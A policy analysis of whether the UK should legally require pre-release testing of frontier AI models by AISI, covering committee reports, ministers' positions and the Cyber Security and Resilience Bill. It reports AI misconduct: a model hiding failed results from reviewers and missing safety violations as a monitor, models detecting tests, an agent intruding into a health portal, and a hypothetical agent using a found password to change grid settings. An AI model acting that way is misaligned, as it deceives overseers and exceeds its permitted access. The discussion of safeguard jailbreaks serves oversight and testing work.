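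Results also depend on how much testers spend on running the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For its May finding, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time. In the cyber ranges it allowed up to 100 million, and it thought performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. A criminal group or hostile state can pay for more attempts than a testing team on a deadline. Better scaffolds also improve performance, and anyone with access to a model can build one after its release. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%.

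Developers also keep changing their models. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer one under the same name. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI could have met a legal requirement for a single test before launch without discovering this result.

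### Which decisions can a result support?

If testers can repeatedly make a model do something dangerous, a government has good grounds to ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, even if nobody knows why the model did it or whether it recognised it was being tested. If the testers used a jailbreak, the developer can fix the weakness and the testers can try the same attack on the new version, though other attacks may still work. If a model has a dangerous ability but its safeguards hold for now, the developer might release it to a small group first and monitor how they use it.

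Test results can support a warning even when they are imprecise. Hospitals and banks should improve their cyber security whether the doubling time is four months or six, and AISI passes its work on cyber trends to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. A legal limit tied to a particular score would need much more reliable measurements, which the May suite could no longer provide for the strongest models.

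AISI is right not to certify models as safe, because no current test can show that a model is safe. If testers find nothing, the model may be harmless, it may have detected the test and behaved differently, or the testers may have run out of time. A minister cannot tell which from the result alone. The Institute for Security and Technology considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants models controlled mainly through gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether they may stay in use. A testing duty would fit that approach if it let AISI test a model again after release, when the developer has changed it or users have discovered new capabilities.

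## Who has proposed what, and where does the government stand?

As of December 2026, the British government wants independent experts to check frontier models but does not want a British law requiring developers to give them access. A Commons committee with a Labour majority thinks voluntary cooperation is too weak and has called for legal powers over access to models. AISI has warned the prime minister that AI may advance beyond human control, but it has not publicly pressed for powers of its own.

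### The promise of 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. He never introduced a bill. Officials under Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor as prime minister, later worked on a law to compel testing, but The Guardian reported in September 2026 that this work had lapsed.

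Kyle's pledge might have changed less than it seemed to, because companies had agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments only to consider outside evaluation where appropriate. Making that commitment binding would have required them to consider evaluation, but not to allow it. To give AISI a right to see an unreleased model, Parliament would have had to create a new duty.

### The Business Committee's ten gaps

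The fullest recent case for legislation is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack, but it does not commit any of those parties.

The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October and agreed the report four weeks later. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes the first day of evidence. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

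The committee argued that AISI has done "invaluable work" through voluntary cooperation, but that such cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will get early access to new models, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. The committee therefore named the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy, and made recommendations on all ten. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

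This argument holds no matter how often companies have refused, because a voluntary arrangement can fail at any time, as Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without AISI showed. But the committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That makes it harder to show that a British law would work better than voluntary cooperation.

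The table lists the ten gaps and assesses how far a testing duty would fill each one.

| Gap named by the committee | Would a testing duty fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | No. Ministers or Parliament would still have to set them |
| No statutory powers for model access | Yes |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly. Testers can check claims about a model more easily than claims about a company's procedures |
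| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Only if the duty began well before release |
| No safety evidence required before release | Partly. Tests produce evidence, but AISI would have to find it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Partly. AISI could warn before a developer published an open-weight model |
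| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

A law limited to testing would therefore not cover most of the committee's list. In particular, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Making that decision depend on test results would also require a power to block release.

The committee did not expect one law to do everything. It thought that five approaches might be necessary together:

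- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A testing duty fits best with the targeted laws. The duty to prevent harm could matter more, because it would make the developer responsible for finding dangers in its own model. With a testing duty alone, AISI would have to find them, with less time with the model and less knowledge of how the developer trained it.

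The committee also made an economic case, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Using OECD estimates of productivity growth, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The claim about trust is plausible, but the figures are the top of a range, and they do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation or whether compulsory testing would raise trust.

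### A different committee with a different law in mind

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had also asked for an AI law. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the existing law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

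The committee was mostly concerned with harm that AI already does. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their products, even though those businesses often know less about the risks. It wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

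Most of this has little to do with unreleased frontier models. A face recognition system can violate someone's privacy without being a frontier model, and AISI gave up work on bias when Kyle narrowed its remit in 2025. Both committees can therefore be cited in support of AI legislation in Britain, but only the Business Committee's report directly supports statutory access for frontier testing. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how best to reduce them, so a minister who promised "an AI bill" would still have to decide which risks it should address and how.

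### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI companies will soon use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Burnham had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The directors told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They also feared that development could speed up while people's ability to monitor it weakened.

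Their evidence that this had begun came partly from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its use of research agents in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both companies chose their own measures, and "led" could cover a wide range of human involvement, but Anthropic's increase over six months is too large to explain easily by definitions alone.

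AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra give another reason to worry about using AI to supervise AI. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought. In 85% of runs, it suspected someone was examining it.

In their main conclusion, the directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham added this in his own words between two quotations.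 In the quoted passage, AISI says only that it is highly uncertain how far the process will go.

None of the passages that Burnham read out or journalists quoted contains a request for legal powers. This is consistent with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published on 12 October 2026. In it, AISI staff wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to work with the industry on best practice that might later inform formal technical standards.

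AISI would have good reasons to keep quiet about statutory powers even if its directors wanted them, so its silence does not show that it thinks the powers are unnecessary. Its staff are civil servants, who are expected to support ministers' policy in public, and they need the companies' cooperation for their next test.

In October, AISI warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a company uses a powerful model internally for months to build the next one, a test shortly before public release comes too late for much of the danger. The letter therefore supports oversight inside the companies more strongly than a single check before launch.

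### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham presented the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and make AI a priority when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the agreement. People should be able to control AI, recognise when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

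The third guardrail comes closest to a testing duty. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would address AISI's concern about risks during development much better than a short test at the end. But he did not say who would appoint them, what they could demand to see or what would happen if a company refused. The guardrail on control also does not make clear whether governments could step in or only developers.

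He wants to keep models away from bad actors. If companies do this by limiting who can use the models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, government testers could find it harder to get access. An agreement would need to make an exception for them.

For now, Burnham is offering companies AISI's expertise and asking them to be transparent. He has also offered its help to other countries, and AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Budget provided another £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but none of these measures obliges developers to do anything.

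Byrne, who chairs the Business Committee, welcomed the principles and said they echoed the committee's report. He asked whether the companies would go along with them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was necessary.

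The G20's timetable is a weakness, because its leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. G20 agreements are usually political promises, so even a successful summit might produce something closer to the Seoul commitments than to a law. The advantage of the G20 is that both the United States and China belong to it, and Britain has no other obvious way to bind the companies' home governments.

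Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, also called for outside checks in her speech on 5 December. She asked the laboratories to make testing before release the norm. That could happen without a law, so her speech supports the practice of testing more clearly than it supports a statutory duty.

### Reynolds says no to a legal duty

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was much clearer the next day. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and thought it would be counter-productive. His main worry was that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that the race between the United States and China drives much of AI development.

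*UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. That is true, but the Business Committee had not claimed otherwise and had warned that no single approach would be enough. His argument about access is much more serious, because a law that drove away the best models would leave AISI with less to test and British businesses with worse tools. A later section examines the evidence for the access argument.

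Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He and Reynolds disagree about what American companies would do next, but they may not differ much on the law itself, since Parliament can plainly regulate products on the British market.

According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that some officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. This objection applies to a regulator, but Parliament could give AISI a right to test models without asking it to license or fine anyone. It is unclear whether companies would care about the difference.

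Reynolds's position is closer to Burnham's than it first appears. Burnham wants independent checks by international agreement, and Reynolds objects to Britain acting alone. Their combined policy is to test voluntarily at home while seeking common rules abroad. The difficulty is that a company can still decline Burnham's offer until those rules exist.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation altogether. In September a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). That framework consists of general laws, such as those on data protection, product safety and online safety. In October the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the next section examines.

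Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has given a different reason for not legislating. At Labour's autumn conference he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

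Breese also quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or licenses. If it copies without permission, the copyright owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. More importantly for testing, a ban on training frontier models in Britain would not cover models trained in California and sold in London, which are the models AISI mostly wants to see.

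### Campaigners, parties and companies

Some campaigners want much more than testing. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the group regards as an extinction risk on the scale of nuclear war. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause. If they are right, a testing duty is far too weak, because AISI could test a dangerous model well and still be unable to prevent the next one. They could still support the duty as a first step. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that scores of parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems, a broader aim that a testing duty might partly satisfy.

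The opposition parties have been less specific. The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across the economy in their 2024 manifesto, but not a duty to submit frontier models to AISI. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government said in February 2024 that every country would eventually need to legislate, once it understood the risks better, which is close to Labour ministers' current position.

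Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, went further with a private member's bill, which he introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill, which never became law, would have created an AI Authority and required businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to let accredited auditors examine their systems. It is the most concrete British precedent for compulsory outside checks, but a poor template for a duty aimed at a handful of frontier developers, because it would have covered a bank's lending software as well as a new OpenAI model.

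The companies' clearest joint position is still the set of commitments they signed in Seoul. Burnham's account suggests that some of their leaders would now welcome firmer guardrails. However, "intervention" could mean an international agreement or an American law, and a company may want either without also wanting a British testing duty.

### What does the public want?

YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and TIME published the results the following month. In the poll, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for regulation and chose the questions, but the 87% majority is too large for that alone to explain.

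The question's wording is a bigger problem, because no current test can prove that a model is safe. Most respondents were therefore supporting something AISI could not deliver. People may well accept imperfect testing instead, but the question did not cover that.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is the power to halt deployment on the Business Committee's list, and it goes beyond access for testing.

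Both polls are about two years old, a long time in this field. They are good evidence that the public does not object to regulating AI in principle, but they do not settle the dispute with Reynolds, because people who like the idea of a safety law might change their minds if it meant waiting months for a model that Americans could already use.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the main positions. "Open" means that the proposal, as outlined above, leaves the point undecided.

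| Proposal | Duty on developers | Body | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's pledge, 2024 | Keep the voluntary commitments, which would become binding | AISI as an arm's-length body | Development of the most powerful models | Open |
| Lord Holmes's bill, 2023 and 2025 | Allow accredited auditors to examine systems | A new AI Authority | Developing, deploying or using AI in a business | Left to secondary legislation |
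| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Take more responsibility for preventing harm | A new oversight body | Risk to people's rights, at any level of capability | Open |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Give access to models, provide safety evidence and report incidents | Open | Release, with controls on earlier internal use | Power to restrict or halt deployment |
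| Burnham's Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Be open about risks and accept independent checks | Independent experts, with help from AISI | Open | Open |
| Metreweli's speech, December 2026 | Accept testing as a norm | Open | Before release | None proposed |
| Reynolds's position, December 2026 | No legal duty to accept testing | AISI, by agreement | A company's consent | None |
| ControlAI | Do not develop superintelligence | Open | Development of superintelligence | Prohibition; penalties open |

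## What powers would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill give ministers over AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules that protect the computer systems behind Britain's essential services, such as electricity, hospitals and drinking water. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill. A critic of the amendment writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies and test their systems, which is closer to a testing duty than anything else ministers have proposed. But the bill covers essential services and their suppliers, and an unreleased model is not part of any of those services, so AISI would still have no general right to test models before release.

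### What the bill does without the AI clause

The current Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations apply to operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* quotes a minister telling Parliament that the regulations' scope is "precise" and that the government regulates "only where we must".

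The bill would extend regulation to data centres above a certain size and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate a business as a critical supplier to an essential service (Cyber Exchange, *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2025). An AI developer would most likely come under the bill through such a designation.

Ministers could make regulations, which are secondary legislation, for the organisations the bill covers. Under Part 4, they could also give directions, which are orders to particular organisations, when a threat to computer systems puts national security at risk.

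### What the AI clause would add

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause, saying it would let ministers decide largely for themselves when to inspect an AI company or test its systems. Smith says ministers could also order developers to test their own models, and penalise any company that refused.

The government describes its aims more modestly. A week before tabling the amendment, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and how to investigate AI incidents so others could learn from them. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the bill should protect essential services from loss of control. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI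 cyber threats* summarises the amendment as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them happening again.

These accounts are compatible, because it is hard to find out why an agent misbehaved without examining its records and rerunning the model. But they leave unclear how much freedom ministers would have when nothing has gone wrong. A power to test a model after an incident is much narrower than a power to test any model that a hospital or power company uses.

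Who does the testing also matters. If ministers order a developer to test its own model, they have to take the results largely on trust. If they can send in their own testers, they get something close to the testing AISI now does by agreement, at least for the models the bill covers.

Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the amendment. Developers would therefore probably have little to comply with when the bill became law. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who argued that the success of compulsory incident reporting depends on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the rules define an incident. She also wanted companies to monitor agents as they run, because an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare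 portal had taken months to come to light.

The government has promised to work through the detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures, but it is less certain how open that process would be. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment requiring ministers to consult the public for at least eight weeks before making regulations under the relevant parts of the bill, with a shorter period for urgent cases (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). The government's own amendments on national security, in the same list, require a minister to consult only "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". That wording would allow a minister to consult only a few AI companies and their largest customers.

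The existing regime has 12 regulators, mostly divided by sector, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* by ADS, which represents aerospace, defence and security companies. ADS expected the Technology Secretary to keep the regulators consistent. Burnham's July reorganisation abolished that post and put cyber security in the culture department, separate from AI, which is in the Cabinet Office. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons warned that the split raised difficult questions for cyber legislation. A government amendment would partly address the split by also letting the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, use the national security powers.

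An energy regulator is unlikely to employ people who can test a frontier model, so it would probably ask for help from AISI, which is already working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. AISI would then be helping the regulator use the regulator's powers but would still have no powers of its own.

The bill's ordinary penalties are the best guide to what a developer might face. ADS says they are based on turnover, with a maximum of £17 million for critical suppliers. The bill as introduced capped penalties for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a developer with a turnover of £10 billion, 4% would be £400 million.

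National security directions have their own enforcement system of inspections, formal notices and fines. The Lords Constitution Committee recommended a right of appeal against those fines, and Clement-Jones proposed an appeal in which a tribunal would consider the merits of the decision. Judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister in court, mostly concerns whether the minister acted lawfully.

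The government also proposed limiting overseas information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should reassure an American developer worried about its secrets reaching China, though it would not stop Britain from passing them to the US government.

### Does it reach AI companies "anywhere in the world"?

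Smith writes that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". This is right about where a company can be based. Under the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), the rules for operators of essential services apply to a person "whether or not the person is established in the United Kingdom". The law firm Travers Smith says in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the organisations the Bill adds are covered wherever they are established, if they provide relevant services in the UK.

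The bill can therefore cover a company based abroad, but only if the company has a connection to Britain. Smith's own explanation includes such a connection: if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. A Californian company whose models no British essential service uses would not be covered in this way. The headline claim is therefore too broad, though perhaps not by much in practice, since the leading developers sell to almost every industry.

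Smith's argument is weaker when extended to products built on open-weight models. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier only if it supplied goods or services directly to the organisation that depended on them. A developer that posts a model online for anyone to download may have no contract with the energy company and may not know that the company uses the model. Unless the AI clause changes that condition, a regulator would struggle to treat the developer as a direct supplier. The same problem could arise when an energy company buys an agent from a British software firm that rents the model from someone else.

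Whether a British minister could make a foreign company obey is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.

### An agent at an energy company

Suppose a company that runs part of the electricity network builds an agent to plan repairs, using a model it rents directly from an American developer. The company tells the agent to propose changes to the network's settings but not to make them. One Monday night the agent finds an engineer's password, uses it to change a setting and cuts off power to 30,000 homes for two hours.

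The story is invented, but it resembles incidents from the summer that Narayan described in September. In those incidents, people gave agents a task, usually with some rules, and left them to work for hours or days. The agents chose their own methods and did things their operators had not intended.

The energy company would have to act first, and it could switch off the agent without waiting for an order. Under the bill as introduced, it would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a full report within 72 hours. The regulator should therefore have the main facts by Friday, and could then inspect the company and ask for its records.

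Those records might not explain much. The company would know what instructions it gave and which commands the agent ran. The developer may be the only one that can see the model's full reasoning, and it alone knows how it trained the model and whether other customers have reported the same behaviour. The AI clause would make the most difference here. If ministers had made the necessary regulations and the developer was covered, they could demand the information, inspect the developer and have someone test whether the model would repeat the behaviour. AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 episode shows what such a test can reveal. If the incident happened before the regulations were in force, ministers could only ask the developer to help.

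Now suppose investigators find that several other network companies use the same model, and the minister fears a much larger power cut. The government's September amendments would create "vendor-related directions" for national security risks from somebody else's goods or services. The minister could use one to order the energy company to stop using the model, disable or modify it, provide information or bring in an approved security expert. This would apply whether or not the vendor is established in Britain.

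Before giving a direction, the minister would normally consult the energy company and the developer, but could, on national security grounds, skip the consultation or keep the direction secret. The energy company could receive a direction only if regulations named it or companies of its kind. Both Houses would usually have to approve these regulations in advance. In an emergency, the regulations could take effect immediately but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

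A vendor-related direction goes to the customer, which makes it easier to enforce than an order to a company in San Francisco. But the government learns nothing about the model from it unless the customer already has the information.

Another amendment would let the minister give a different kind of direction to the developer itself, if it provides "essential goods or services". The government defines these as goods or services without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. The model probably does not qualify if engineers can plan the repairs themselves while the agent is off, but it might if the company has let go of the people who used to do that work. The minister would also need to find a risk to national security, and a single two-hour power cut may not be one.

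### Did the clause come too late for scrutiny?

The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 but proposed the AI clause eleven months later, after the Commons had finished its own consideration of the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the remaining stages on 16 June 2026, and UK Parliament's list includes a Lords version dated the following day. Smith complains that the government tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments and that Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine it.

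The government has a partial defence. Several of the incidents Narayan described, including AISI's own, took place or came to light after MPs had dealt with the bill. An amendment made in the Lords also has to go back to the Commons, so MPs would get a vote on it, although no Commons committee would go through it line by line.

But parliamentarians had been raising the subject for months. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that in February Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that incident reports should identify new kinds of failure involving machine learning, even when someone had prevented the harm. Ministers took up very similar near-miss reporting in October. In July senior lawmakers warned that the bill did not deal effectively with AI, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Ministers could have drafted a clause earlier, and the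 amendment was tabled seven days after Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians.

The complaint about scrutiny is therefore stronger than the complaint about reach. Scrutiny also matters more than usual here because so much would depend on secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject. A Lords committee that examines ministers' powers had already objected to another part of the bill that would let ministers change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for codes of practice by regulation.

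The clause was still a proposal when Smith wrote about it on 24 October. On 18 November the Business Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting and statutory access to models as gaps in British policy, so the clause had evidently not closed them. Peers and MPs can change the bill until both Houses agree on the text, and ADS expects it to come into force in phases after it becomes law. The powers described here are those the government sought in October, and they do not yet bind developers.

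### What the clause leaves out

The table applies the clause to some of the situations that concern AISI. The answers assume that ministers have made the regulations they need.

| Situation | Could ministers use the AI clause? |
|---|---|
| An agent at a power company acts beyond its instructions and causes harm | Yes, if the developer counts as a critical supplier |
| Staff stop the same agent just in time | Probably, since near misses are one of the government's stated concerns |
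| A developer has finished a model and plans to release it next month | Not merely because the model is new and powerful |
| A developer offers a cyber model only to American organisations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1 | No, unless a British essential service depends on it in some other way |
| A public chatbot helps someone plan a biological attack | Probably not, because the harm does not come through an essential service's computers |
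| A developer uses an unreleased model to build the next one | Probably not |

The third row is the most important for a testing duty. If a developer already supplies the electricity industry, ministers might be able to demand tests of a new version before power companies switch to it. That would be useful, but the power would depend on who the developer's customers were, not on what the model could do. The developer could still release the same version to the public in the meantime.

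The clause also does not appear to give ministers a general power to block a release. When Narayan announced the government's plans, he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office published this alongside a promise to legislate "wherever necessary", but for most models Narayan's instruction remains a request. In December, seven weeks after the government tabled the clause, Reynolds rejected compulsory pre-release testing, which confirms that ministers did not intend the clause to give them such a power.

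Some parliamentarians wanted the bill to go further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems used in them, during an AI emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Such a power would help during an emergency, but it would not help the government identify dangerous models beforehand, and it would not work on copies of a model running in other countries.

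The September list refers to a new clause from Clement-Jones, titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", that came closer to providing what AISI lacks. It would have used the same bill to give AISI its own powers, including the power to enforce rules. This would have made AISI, a research body, much more like a regulator.

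## Should the body that tests models also regulate them?

The body that tests models probably should not also regulate them, though that is no reason to leave access voluntary. Developers tell AISI things they might keep from a body that could fine them or block a release. But Britain already has investigators who can demand evidence without being able to punish anyone. Parliament could give AISI a similar right to test models and give another body the power to block releases.

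### What developers share with a partner

A developer knows much more about its model than testers can learn by using it. Its staff know which weaknesses they have found, how the filters around the model work and what they changed in the last round of training. If they share this, AISI can spend its limited time on attacks that nobody has tried.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described this kind of sharing in September 2025. OpenAI had given AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, a version of the model with some of its refusals removed, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for biological misuse. When AISI's testers got past the safeguards, OpenAI changed them and the testers tried again. AISI sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic let testers see the scores its filters gave their attacks, so they could tell which were close to working. One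 attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching the vulnerability. A computer scientist at AISI told The Star, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

A regulator would find it harder to work like this. If a finding could lead to a fine, the developer would want its lawyers to read each answer before its engineers sent it, and the regulator would need records that could survive an appeal. Both precautions are reasonable, but a nine-day test leaves little time for either.

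Recruitment also helps. AISI hires from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, and it advertises its "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have built frontier models know what to ask for, and their former colleagues are more likely to trust them with it. A regulator could recruit the same people, but it would probably have to restrict which companies they could join afterwards, which would deter some applicants.

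### What dependence on goodwill can cost

If AISI annoys a developer, it may not get access to that company's next model. AISI staff could therefore soften a sentence, delay a result or leave out a model's name without anyone telling them to.

There is little public evidence that this has happened. Ritchie observes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI's evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. That is weak evidence, because the evaluation was meant to measure capabilities. AISI has published embarrassing findings, including those on Mythos 5's behaviour in July. Its letter to Burnham cast doubt on safety techniques across the industry, but AISI is less likely to lose a partner over a general warning than over criticism of one company. Because Narayan will not say which models AISI has tested, outsiders cannot compare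 its findings with what it published.

The people involved also know each other well. Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. His former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, is Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Booth-Smith and de Zoete appeared before MPs in consecutive sessions on 13 October 2026, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

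A month earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had complained to Narayan about Matt Clifford. Clifford, previously the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls this "a clear conflict of interest". She was writing about ARIA, and none of these connections shows that AISI has favoured Anthropic, but they make it harder for AISI to prove that it hasn't. They would matter more if AISI became a regulator, because the same small circle would then be making decisions worth billions of pounds to the companies.

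The more practical complaint is that nobody in Britain can act when AISI and a developer disagree. Westminster Brief records a House of Lords exchange about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. A peer said AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer wanted AISI to have statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch.

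This example illustrates the gap, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong decision. AISI has found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model that AISI can break would block them all. Somebody has to decide how easy an attack must be, and how much harm it must make possible, to justify delaying a launch. Testers can inform that judgement about acceptable risk, but they have no special authority to make it.

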